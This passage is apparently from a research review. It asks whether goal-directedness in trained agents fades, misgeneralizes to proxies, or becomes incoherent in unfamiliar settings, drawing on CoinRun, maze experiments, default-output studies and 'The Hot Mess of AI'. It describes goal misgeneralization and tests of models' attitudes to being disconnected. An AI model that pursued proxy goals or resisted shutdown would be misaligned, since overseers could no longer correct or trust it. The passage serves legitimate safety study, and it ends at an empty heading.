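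Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got there. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The network therefore contained two proxies for the coin, the wall and moving right, but the agent's behavior fitted only the second.

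Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made goal misgeneralization much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

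A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* helps explain why such small shares matter. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses return only on those levels, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that ignores the intended goal. For example, if the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 on average.

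The theorem shows what can happen but not how likely it is. The same reasoning also allows for agents that pursue the goal only some of the time. An agent that goes for a displaced coin in half of the levels loses only half as much as one that never does, so training that allows an agent to ignore the coin every time also allows it to ignore the coin half the time.

Langosco and colleagues also counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on levels where the coin was usually at the end. These became more frequent as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose. One reader of an early version of the results guessed that a few randomly placed coins might teach the agent that it should do something more complicated than run right, without making it competent enough to do so. If that is correct, the two axes are not independent, because an agent with an unclear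 goal also plays worse. Alternatively, looking for a coin may lead the agent past more hazards than running right does. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the two failure rates come from different sets of levels.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the original agent ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it ignored it. Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it less often, which could mean that the coin still attracted them weakly. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their version, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so they concluded that it reached coins only by accident.

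### The agents-and-devices test

The test that Langosco and colleagues used to tell agents from non-agents comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who turned Dennett's question of which stance predicts best into a calculation. They call a system a device if a rule that turns its inputs directly into outputs describes it better, and an agent if a goal does. Their example is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The test has four steps:

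1. Record every move the triangle makes and what it was facing at the time.
2. Work out how well devices predict the moves. A device here is a rule that picks a move from the kind of square ahead and the previous move. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves for each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules. Average the probability that all these rules, including unreliable versions of them, give to the recorded moves.
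3. Work out how well agents predict the moves. An agent here wants to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, find the best moves from every square, and assume that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, and then over the balloons.
4. Compare the two averages. If A is the average for agents and D the average for devices, and both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the triangle is an agent is A / (A + D).

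Averaging penalizes vague explanations. A huge collection of rules can account for almost any path, so it gives each path little probability. The test identified the triangle almost certainly as a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and almost certainly as an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment combined with A being larger than D on average. They checked the definition in a 20×20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal, using paths constructed by simple recipes rather than trained networks. They measured how badly each explanation fitted by the negative logarithm of its probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

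| How the path was constructed | Misfit, agents | Misfit, devices | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Up to 50 random moves, or the memorized route if the path crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

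Three of the recipes are perfectly efficient and the fourth is almost entirely random. The experiment includes no path that heads weakly towards a goal, so it shows only that the test works at the extremes.

The last row is also weaker evidence for a device than it seems. Guessing at random among four moves, fifty times in a row, gives a misfit of 69.3. The device rules predicted the random path about as well as guessing, and the agent models did slightly worse, so neither explained the path well.

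### Why the probability is a poor measure of degree

Orseau and colleagues assume that agents and devices, "and nothing else", can explain any path, so a path that fits neither explanation well still has to count as mostly one or the other. Their test on 100 random moves gave a probability of 0.92 for "device". The misfit was 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents, while random guessing would have given 138.6, a better fit than either.

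The result also depends on which kinds of agent the experimenter includes. In another example, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch to another. The misfit was 92.1 for agents that keep a single goal and 64.5 for devices, so the test would have classed the triangle as a device. After Orseau and colleagues added agents that occasionally switch goals, the misfit fell to 30.3 and the triangle counted as an agent. A mouse that switched goals more often in stranger mazes could therefore seem to lose its purpose under the first version of the test and keep it under the second.

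The probability measures how sure we are that there is some purpose, not how strong the purpose is, so 0.9 doesn't mean more purposeful than 0.6. Every move multiplies the odds. If the odds start even and each move is 10% more probable under the agent models than under the device rules, the odds in favor of "agent" are about 2.6 to 1 after ten moves and nearly 14,000 to 1 after a hundred. On a long enough path, even a slight tendency towards the goal gives a probability close to 1.

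The effect is easy to calculate for a mouse with one possible goal and exactly one best move out of four at every step. If it makes k best moves out of T, the average over all values of ε is

A = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^(T − k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. To keep the arithmetic simple, let D be the probability of the same path under random guessing, (1/4)^T. The last column of the table shows how much better the goal predicts each move than guessing does, assuming we know how often the mouse makes mistakes.

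| Share of best moves | Probability of "agent" after 20 moves | After 100 moves | After 400 moves | Gain per move over guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.006 |
| 25% (random) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

After a hundred moves, the probability that the mouse is an agent is effectively the same whether it is right half the time or nine times in ten. A mouse that is right 40% of the time goes from probably a device to certainly an agent as the moves add up, even though its behavior doesn't change. Like total MEG, the probability could therefore rise in larger mazes while the mouse was becoming less purposeful.

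Orseau and colleagues note that the logarithms are usually more informative than the probabilities. In the grid world of Langosco and colleagues, the evidence favored the agent models over the device rules by about 15, 16 and 20 nats on the three efficient kinds of path, although all three probabilities are 0.9999. But the logarithms also grow with the length of the path. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the evidence favored the agent models by 11.5 nats. The margin was only 6.9 nats for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, so the less efficient path provided stronger evidence of a goal.

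Dividing by the number of moves gives roughly the last column, which is close to MEG per move and falls smoothly as the mouse makes more mistakes. The ingredients of the test can therefore also give a graded measure, but that measure no longer sorts policies into two groups.

### Cases that fit neither description

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure by whether the model is capable of the intended task, rather than by comparing likelihoods. They count a model as capable of a task if it could become good at it with little further training, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task but performs some other task well instead. If the model isn't capable of the intended task, the failure is one of capability.

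This definition could leave a mouse without a category if it still drifts towards the cheese, but only slightly more often than chance. A little training in the new maze might restore its performance, so it hasn't lost the capability. But it doesn't perform any task well, so it isn't pursuing a wrong goal either. Langosco and colleagues' definition would put such a mouse in one category or the other.

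Shah and colleagues also chose their examples for clarity. In each one, the model's skills had to visibly survive the change, and the model had to score nearly as well as possible on some goal. They point out that they designed many of the examples deliberately, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. They are equally weak evidence of how often agents end up somewhere between keeping their purpose and losing it.

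One of Shah and colleagues' examples does have an intermediate outcome. In a grid world with apples, monsters and shields, the best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, the agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes, but it didn't go after shields alone. They describe its goal as lying in the middle of a spectrum.

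This does not necessarily mean that the agent's goal-directedness is fading. An agent that consistently valued shields at half the worth of apples would be fully purposeful, but it could collect the same number of each as a less purposeful agent that wavered between the two. Shah and colleagues report average totals over 100 episodes, which can't distinguish these cases.

### Maze agents with consistent preferences

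The best evidence that purpose survives in unfamiliar settings comes from Brown and Young's maze experiments. Of their 108 agents, 12 learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, and 96 learned to find one object and later a different one. The agents then faced mazes containing two objects drawn from 24 combinations of color and shape, including one color and two shapes that none of them had trained on. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not rewarded the agents for preferring one of these objects to another, so they could have chosen haphazardly.

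To test whether each agent ranked the objects consistently, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In this system, the chance that an agent picks one object over another depends only on the difference between the objects' scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. No set of scores could predict every choice of an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

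The result is impressive, but it concerns the direction of preferences, not their strength. Brown and Young left out near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points, and counted a 60–40 preference the same as a 100–0 one. Their baseline predictor, which always guessed an even split, missed the actual split by 21 points on average, which implies that the favorite typically won about 71% of the choices.

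The 89.73% also leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 moves. If goal-directedness fades, these time-outs should become more common as the objects become less familiar. Brown and Young recorded them for every agent and pair, but the paper doesn't report an overall rate or compare the rates for familiar and unfamiliar objects. According to an appendix, agents typically don't pursue most objects. Reaching nothing has a score of 0, and most objects score lower. When both objects in a maze have negative scores, the most likely outcome is that the agent reaches neither.

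Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. Its published fitted parameters can be used to estimate how often an agent trained only on red crosses times out, reaching neither of the two objects in a maze. The estimate is about 19% of episodes when the objects are a red cross and a green circle, 34% when a blue cross replaces the red cross, and 71% when a red ring replaces it. It is also 71% for a green circle and a green hollow diamond, which share neither color nor shape with the training goal. The model tracks relative preferences better than it tracks how often agents reach any object, but these estimates suggest that an agent's pull towards an object weakens in steps as the object shares less with its goal, and that shape matters more than color.

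Defenders of the two-way split can reply that this agent still wants crosses, so its purpose is intact even in a maze that contains none. Whether they are right depends on what the agents do in their 200 moves. In an 8×8 maze, an agent moving at random would often bump into one of the two objects in that time, so frequent time-outs suggest that agents get stuck or pace back and forth instead of searching. Brown and Young have released their data, so anyone could, without training new agents, count the time-outs for objects that share two, one or no features with an agent's training goal.

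## The view that networks fall back on a default output as inputs become stranger

In Brown and Young's mazes, an object's estimated pull on an agent weakened in steps as the object shared less with the agent's training goal. This is hard to explain if an agent either keeps its purpose or loses it entirely, and a general tendency of neural networks may explain it better. When Kang and colleagues gave trained networks increasingly strange images and text, the outputs drifted towards a single answer, usually close to the best one a network could give if it ignored its input.

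Kang and colleagues call it the optimal constant solution. A loss function measures how wrong an output is, and training tries to make the average loss small. The definition is

optimal constant solution = the fixed output c that minimizes the average of loss(c, correct answer) over the training examples

The loss function therefore determines the default. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting inputs into classes, the default is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 0.1 each for ten equally common classes. With squared error, it is the average of the training targets. With the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where the network predicts a value and its uncertainty, the default is that same average with a wide spread around it.

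Kang and colleagues used squared error to train networks to predict the reward for naming each class or abstaining. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. The default is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, which suggests that designers could choose a loss whose default is cautious.

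### Eight datasets and three loss functions

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews. The image datasets were small photographs of ten kinds of things, the larger ImageNet collection, household objects, two sets of finer categories, skin lesions, and faces labeled by age. The test inputs differed from the training inputs in ways such as added noise or blur, sketches in place of photographs, and patients from another country.

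The gap between the networks' outputs and the default shrank as inputs moved further from the training distribution, as measured by the classifier score. This held for all three loss functions and for both image and text networks. The Gaussian networks also predicted a larger spread as inputs became stranger, as the default requires, which a general tendency toward smaller outputs would not explain.

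For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift by keeping only the test reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may account for some of the movement towards the default on those reviews. Each point on their plots is also an average over a whole dataset, so the plots don't show whether every output moves part of the way to the default or a growing share moves all the way.

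### How the signal from the input shrinks

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by a weight matrix, adds a set of constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The biases are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues propose that the default emerges in four steps:

1. Training leaves weight matrices that respond strongly to only a few directions, meaning particular combinations of features. Training inputs produce features that lie largely along those directions.
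2. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that overlap less with those directions. Kang and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of the features' length lay along the directions that the matrix amplifies most. The share fell as they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs.
3. The product of features and weights is therefore smaller, and the next layer receives a weaker signal. The loss grows from layer to layer, and in the later layers the signal consistently shrank as inputs became stranger.
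4. The biases come to dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and computed what the remaining layers would produce, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution.

The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale the signal as it passes through.

Kang and colleagues analyzed why the biases should add up to the best constant answer in a simplified case, a network that sorts inputs into two classes and has a bias only in its last layer. The network uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier work had shown that training pushes such networks towards small weights. In deep and wide ones, each weight matrix then responds to little more than one direction. Kang and colleagues proved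 that if the features of unfamiliar inputs have only a small component along that direction in even one layer, the output before the bias is also small. The bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If the mix of labels there resembles the mix in the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant answer.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that unfamiliar inputs usually have little component along this direction, because training never adjusted the network for them. Their measurements support the conjecture, but the theorem doesn't show it.

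*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) also predicts a weakening signal, using a different mathematical approach. It treats what a network learns as a set of corrections from its training examples. Each correction mostly helps inputs that affect the network's weights in a similar way to the example it came from, so unfamiliar inputs get "weak or ambiguous corrections". A network trained on the digits 0 to 4 predicted badly even on new samples close to its training data, and worse on samples further away. Weak corrections would explain why the output stops changing with the input, but the biases are still needed to explain which output the network settles on.

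### Inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues also report two cases in which strange inputs moved outputs away from the default. In one, they shifted each pixel in images of digits slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. A classifier could tell these images from the originals, but the network's outputs were further from the default on the altered digits than on ordinary ones, and its internal signals were larger in every layer. Changes chosen to mislead the network probably align the features with its weights.

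The other case was a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the default. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, moved them further away, and the estimated ages rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Whether goal-directedness fades through this mechanism therefore depends on the kind of novelty. Two mazes could have the same classifier score, yet one in muted colors might weaken the features that a mouse's network uses to find cheese, while one with yellow tiles might activate them everywhere.

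### What a default would look like in a policy

Kang and colleagues studied single predictions and single decisions and left multi-step tasks to later work, so applying their result to an agent in a maze is an inference.

For a policy trained to copy demonstrations with a cross-entropy loss, the default is the frequency of each move in the demonstrations. Suppose a mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the demonstrated moves were 40% up, 40% right, 10% left and 10% down. With no useful signal from its input, the mouse would still tend towards the upper right corner. An observer might conclude that it wanted to go there, although it would move the same way in any maze. If the cheese had been spread evenly, all four moves would have been about equally common, and the default would look aimless.

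Training by reward may produce a different default. Suppose the left turn is correct at 60% of junctions, and the mouse learns to tell which ones from what it sees. After successful training it goes left 60% of the time, but the best policy that ignores the input always goes left. A default that matches the mouse's average behavior has an entropy of 0.67 nats, while a default of always going left has an entropy of 0.

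The table uses invented numbers to show how a shrinking signal from the input would change the mouse's choice at a junction where the cheese is up. A policy network usually gives each move a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. At full strength, the signal adds 4 to the score for "up". One version of the network has biases that favor no move, and the other has biases that add 2 to the score for "right".

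| Share of the signal left | Probability of "up", no bias | Probability of "up", bias to the right | Probability of "right", bias to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

As the signal weakens, the mouse without a bias gradually starts moving at random, while the mouse with a bias gradually switches from following the cheese to going right. A researcher who compared only the top and bottom rows might call this switch goal misgeneralization. With the bias, policy entropy rises from 0.51 nats to 1.06 when half the signal is left, then falls to 0.92 as the bias takes over. Entropy can therefore fall while the cheese's influence on the mouse is still weakening.

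In CoinRun, agents succeed largely by moving right, so a default output could look like pursuit of the "move right" proxy. But a policy that ignored its input couldn't time its jumps. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, so most of its network must still have been responding to what was on the screen.

### Defaults in language models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of defaults in a system trained by reward. The model was Llama 2 7B, and the tasks were multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before the extra training, known as fine-tuning.

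In one experiment, the correct answers to familiar fine-tuning questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. When the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions also had evenly spread answers, the predictions approached a quarter for each letter. The default therefore reflected the training examples the model had found unfamiliar, rather than the average of all its training. By analogy, a mouse's default might depend mostly on the training mazes that remained unfamiliar to it.

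They also fine-tuned the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. A blind guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average, which is between the two scores for abstaining, so the model approached the best blind choice in both cases. However, if the correct answers were evenly spread, always answering B would have scored as much on average as guessing at random, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the guesses varied. Each question also needed only one answer, whereas a wrong turn in a maze changes what the mouse faces next.

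Language models also seem to have learned ways of moving towards a default. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so its optimal constant solution would be how often each token occurs in text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that models approach this frequency distribution when they are very uncertain. The researchers identified some neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, and others that reduce confidence without much changing which token comes first. The second kind add to the internal signal in directions that barely affect the output, which causes the final normalization layer to scale down the whole signal, including the part that determines the output.

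Such neurons are also useful on familiar text, where the next word is often impossible to predict with confidence. They therefore show how a network can fall back on a default, but not that novelty causes it to do so.

### Policy entropy on unfamiliar CoinRun levels

If a policy drifts towards a default of varied actions, its entropy should be higher in unfamiliar situations. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether entropy could identify such situations in CoinRun. They trained 40 agents, each on just four levels for 2.5 million steps, and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. They compared each policy's entropy on screens from the training levels with its entropy on screens from newly generated levels.

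They scored the method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar screen has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Entropy from the fully trained policies scored 0.52 to 0.76, with a median of 0.63. Entropy from copies saved after the first of 150 training updates scored 0.71 to 0.78, with a median of 0.74. Three general-purpose novelty detectors that didn't use the policy had medians of 0.65 to 0.69.

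These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rise in entropy as inputs become stranger. Entropy fell during training as the agents learned what to do. If it rose again whenever a trained agent met something new, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar screens should have been widest at the end of training, but it was usually wider at the start. After one update, an agent also has almost no goal-directedness to lose, so its higher score can't come from losing it.

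Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the early network still responds to general features of the screen, and that further training narrows it to the features that help it play. Two other explanations are possible. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the trained agents may have already learned actions that suited many of the new screens. Or the agents may have run right by default, which has low entropy. The experiment doesn't measure how unfamiliar each screen was, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

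In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, a newer test, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then moved the coin from its usual place and let the agent ask a better agent for help whenever it was uncertain. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's action probabilities, including entropy. All five improved its results, and none was significantly better than the others, but asking at random moments worked significantly better. With the uncertainty measures, the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, but often asked at the far right wall.

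The difference makes sense if novelty depends on what the network represents. The moved coin is new to a human observer, but Trinh and colleagues found evidence that the agent's network hardly represented coins. They trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the raw screen, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal features, and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. In training, the agent had never stood at the wall with the level still running, because the coin there had always ended the level. The rise in uncertainty at the wall is consistent with a policy losing its signal, but it came after the agent had competently run past the coin.

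Nobody has found a reliable alternative. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared, across 19 environments, 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand over to an expert. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

### Policies that become more certain

A robot policy's actions can vary less on unfamiliar inputs, the opposite of what a varied default would predict. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained policies to copy expert demonstrations, including ones for a simulated hand that opens a door. Each policy predicted an average action and a variance, which measures how much its actions should vary around that average. The variance was fairly small along the paths the experts had taken and collapsed to almost zero elsewhere,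 so the policy's actions there were nearly identical each time it met the same input. The collapse worsened during training.

These policies used essentially the same Gaussian loss as Kang and colleagues, whose networks predicted a larger spread on stranger inputs. The results may differ because the hand's policy received only 39 numbers, while an image contains thousands, and Kang and colleagues restricted their hypothesis to inputs with many dimensions. Another reason, suggested by Rudner and colleagues, is that training uses the network's limited capacity to fit the demonstrations, and nothing in the loss makes the network uncertain elsewhere.

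Robotics researchers who want a policy to default to varied actions now build that in. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) write in *XQCfD* that a standard policy network's behavior is undefined outside its training data. They passed the network's features through fixed periodic functions, which make the similarity between two states depend only on how far apart they are. Far from every demonstration, what the policy learned no longer applies, and it returns to a nearly even spread over all actions. Replacing this design with a standard network made further training clearly worse in 6 of 11 robot tasks. If standard networks reliably fell back on varied actions, this design would presumably have helped less often.

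### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence can grow with distance. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From there on, every score changes at a constant rate. One score almost always has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

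Suppose the inputs to a mouse's network have just reached its outermost region, where all four moves have equal scores, and the score for "right" then rises by 0.1 relative to each of the others for every further unit of distance. The probability of "right" is 0.25 at the start, 0.71 after 20 units and 0.98 after 50. It keeps rising as the inputs move further from the training data, whether or not the cheese is to the right.

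The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues tested image networks by scaling random noise beyond the normal brightness range. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a median factor of 1.5 was enough to produce 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of things, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

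Within the normal range, their results partly support Kang and colleagues, but reversion to the default can be very incomplete. The photograph network's average confidence fell from 95% on test photographs like those it was trained on to 80% on house numbers, 76% on photographs of other things and 83% on blurred noise. The default would be 10%, so its confidence moved at most a quarter of the way there, and it was more confident about noise than about unfamiliar photographs. The digit network's confidence moved further, from 99% on digits to 46% on noise.

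Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that both patterns occur, but in different settings. They trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. A ReLU network continues in roughly a straight line, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and the error grows without limit. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs can't exceed fixed limits, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks with GELU units, which are common in language models, usually diverged in both directions. Rocha and colleagues therefore expect divergence from networks that predict unbounded quantities without normalization, and convergence to a constant where inputs have many dimensions and something limits the output, such as normalization or a softmax function.

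A softmax function isn't enough to make a network fall back on a default, however. The networks in Hein and colleagues' theorem have one, but their probabilities still approach certainty, not the average of the training data. Normalization doesn't seem to be necessary, since Kang and colleagues saw the same trends without it. The nature of the input may matter more. A policy that receives a picture of the maze can't receive arbitrarily large numbers, so the mouse's network may well drift towards a default. If the policy receives the mouse's coordinates instead, the mouse could wander far beyond those it had in training and might settle on one direction with growing certainty.

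Both mice would gradually stop responding to where the cheese is. If the cheese were equally likely to be in any direction, MEG for "go to the cheese" would fall towards 0 for both. But policy entropy would fall for the mouse with coordinates, and would rise for the mouse with the picture if its default output spread probability over several actions.

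## The view that failures become incoherent as tasks grow longer and harder

Language models often make a different mistake on each attempt at the same task, unlike a mouse whose default is to go right, which makes the same mistake every time it runs the same strange maze. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the longer a model reasons or acts, the more of its error comes from this inconsistency. If they are right, very capable AI systems may fail at hard tasks in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

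The idea comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the paper. Humans, the most intelligent animals, pursue conflicting goals and undermine their own plans, yet common arguments about AI risk assume that a very intelligent system will pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein asked five people to rank 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains their behavior. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the people ranking coherence disagreed widely, and people may find it harder to see the purpose behind a cleverer creature's behavior, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. The paper measures coherence instead of asking people to judge it.

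### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues add up the variances over a set of questions and divide by the sum of the errors. The result is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

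Each answer to a four-option question can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that answers A four times and B six times has an average answer of (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Each A answer is at a squared distance of 0.72 from the average and each B answer is at 0.32, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48. The total error is 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.2, and error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.4.

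| Ten answers (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main results use a version based on cross-entropy, shown in the last column. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) worked out that when each answer is a single letter, this version is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers.

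### Exams, code, safety questions and a toy optimizer

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times. There were four kinds of task:

- Multiple-choice exams in graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). The example questions in the prompt also varied between attempts.
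- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software by taking a series of actions. The error depends on which of a task's automatic tests the new code passes.
- Questions about the model's attitude to its own safety, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. Some had set options. For open-ended ones there is no clear target, so the researchers converted the answers to vectors and measured only how widely these scattered.
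- A toy optimizer. The researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a simple algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

When questions were grouped by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model tested. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Answers to the open-ended safety questions mostly varied more when the reasoning was longer. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, but the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest.

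Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning is associated with more incoherence. For each question, Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts with reasoning longer than the median to those with shorter reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher when the reasoning was longer.

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with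 size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

In the toy optimizer, larger networks also reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the networks always chose their most probable next token, so each starting point always led to the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between the 4,096 starting points, which is not the same as a model contradicting itself.

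Two methods reduced error-incoherence. Averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of attempts reduced the variance in proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between long and short attempts at the same question.

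Hägele and colleagues didn't test why this happens, but they suggest that small errors accumulate over a sequence of actions unless something corrects them. They also argue that a language model is not naturally an optimizer, because it produces one step after another and almost no systems that do so pursue a fixed objective.

### Objections to the measure

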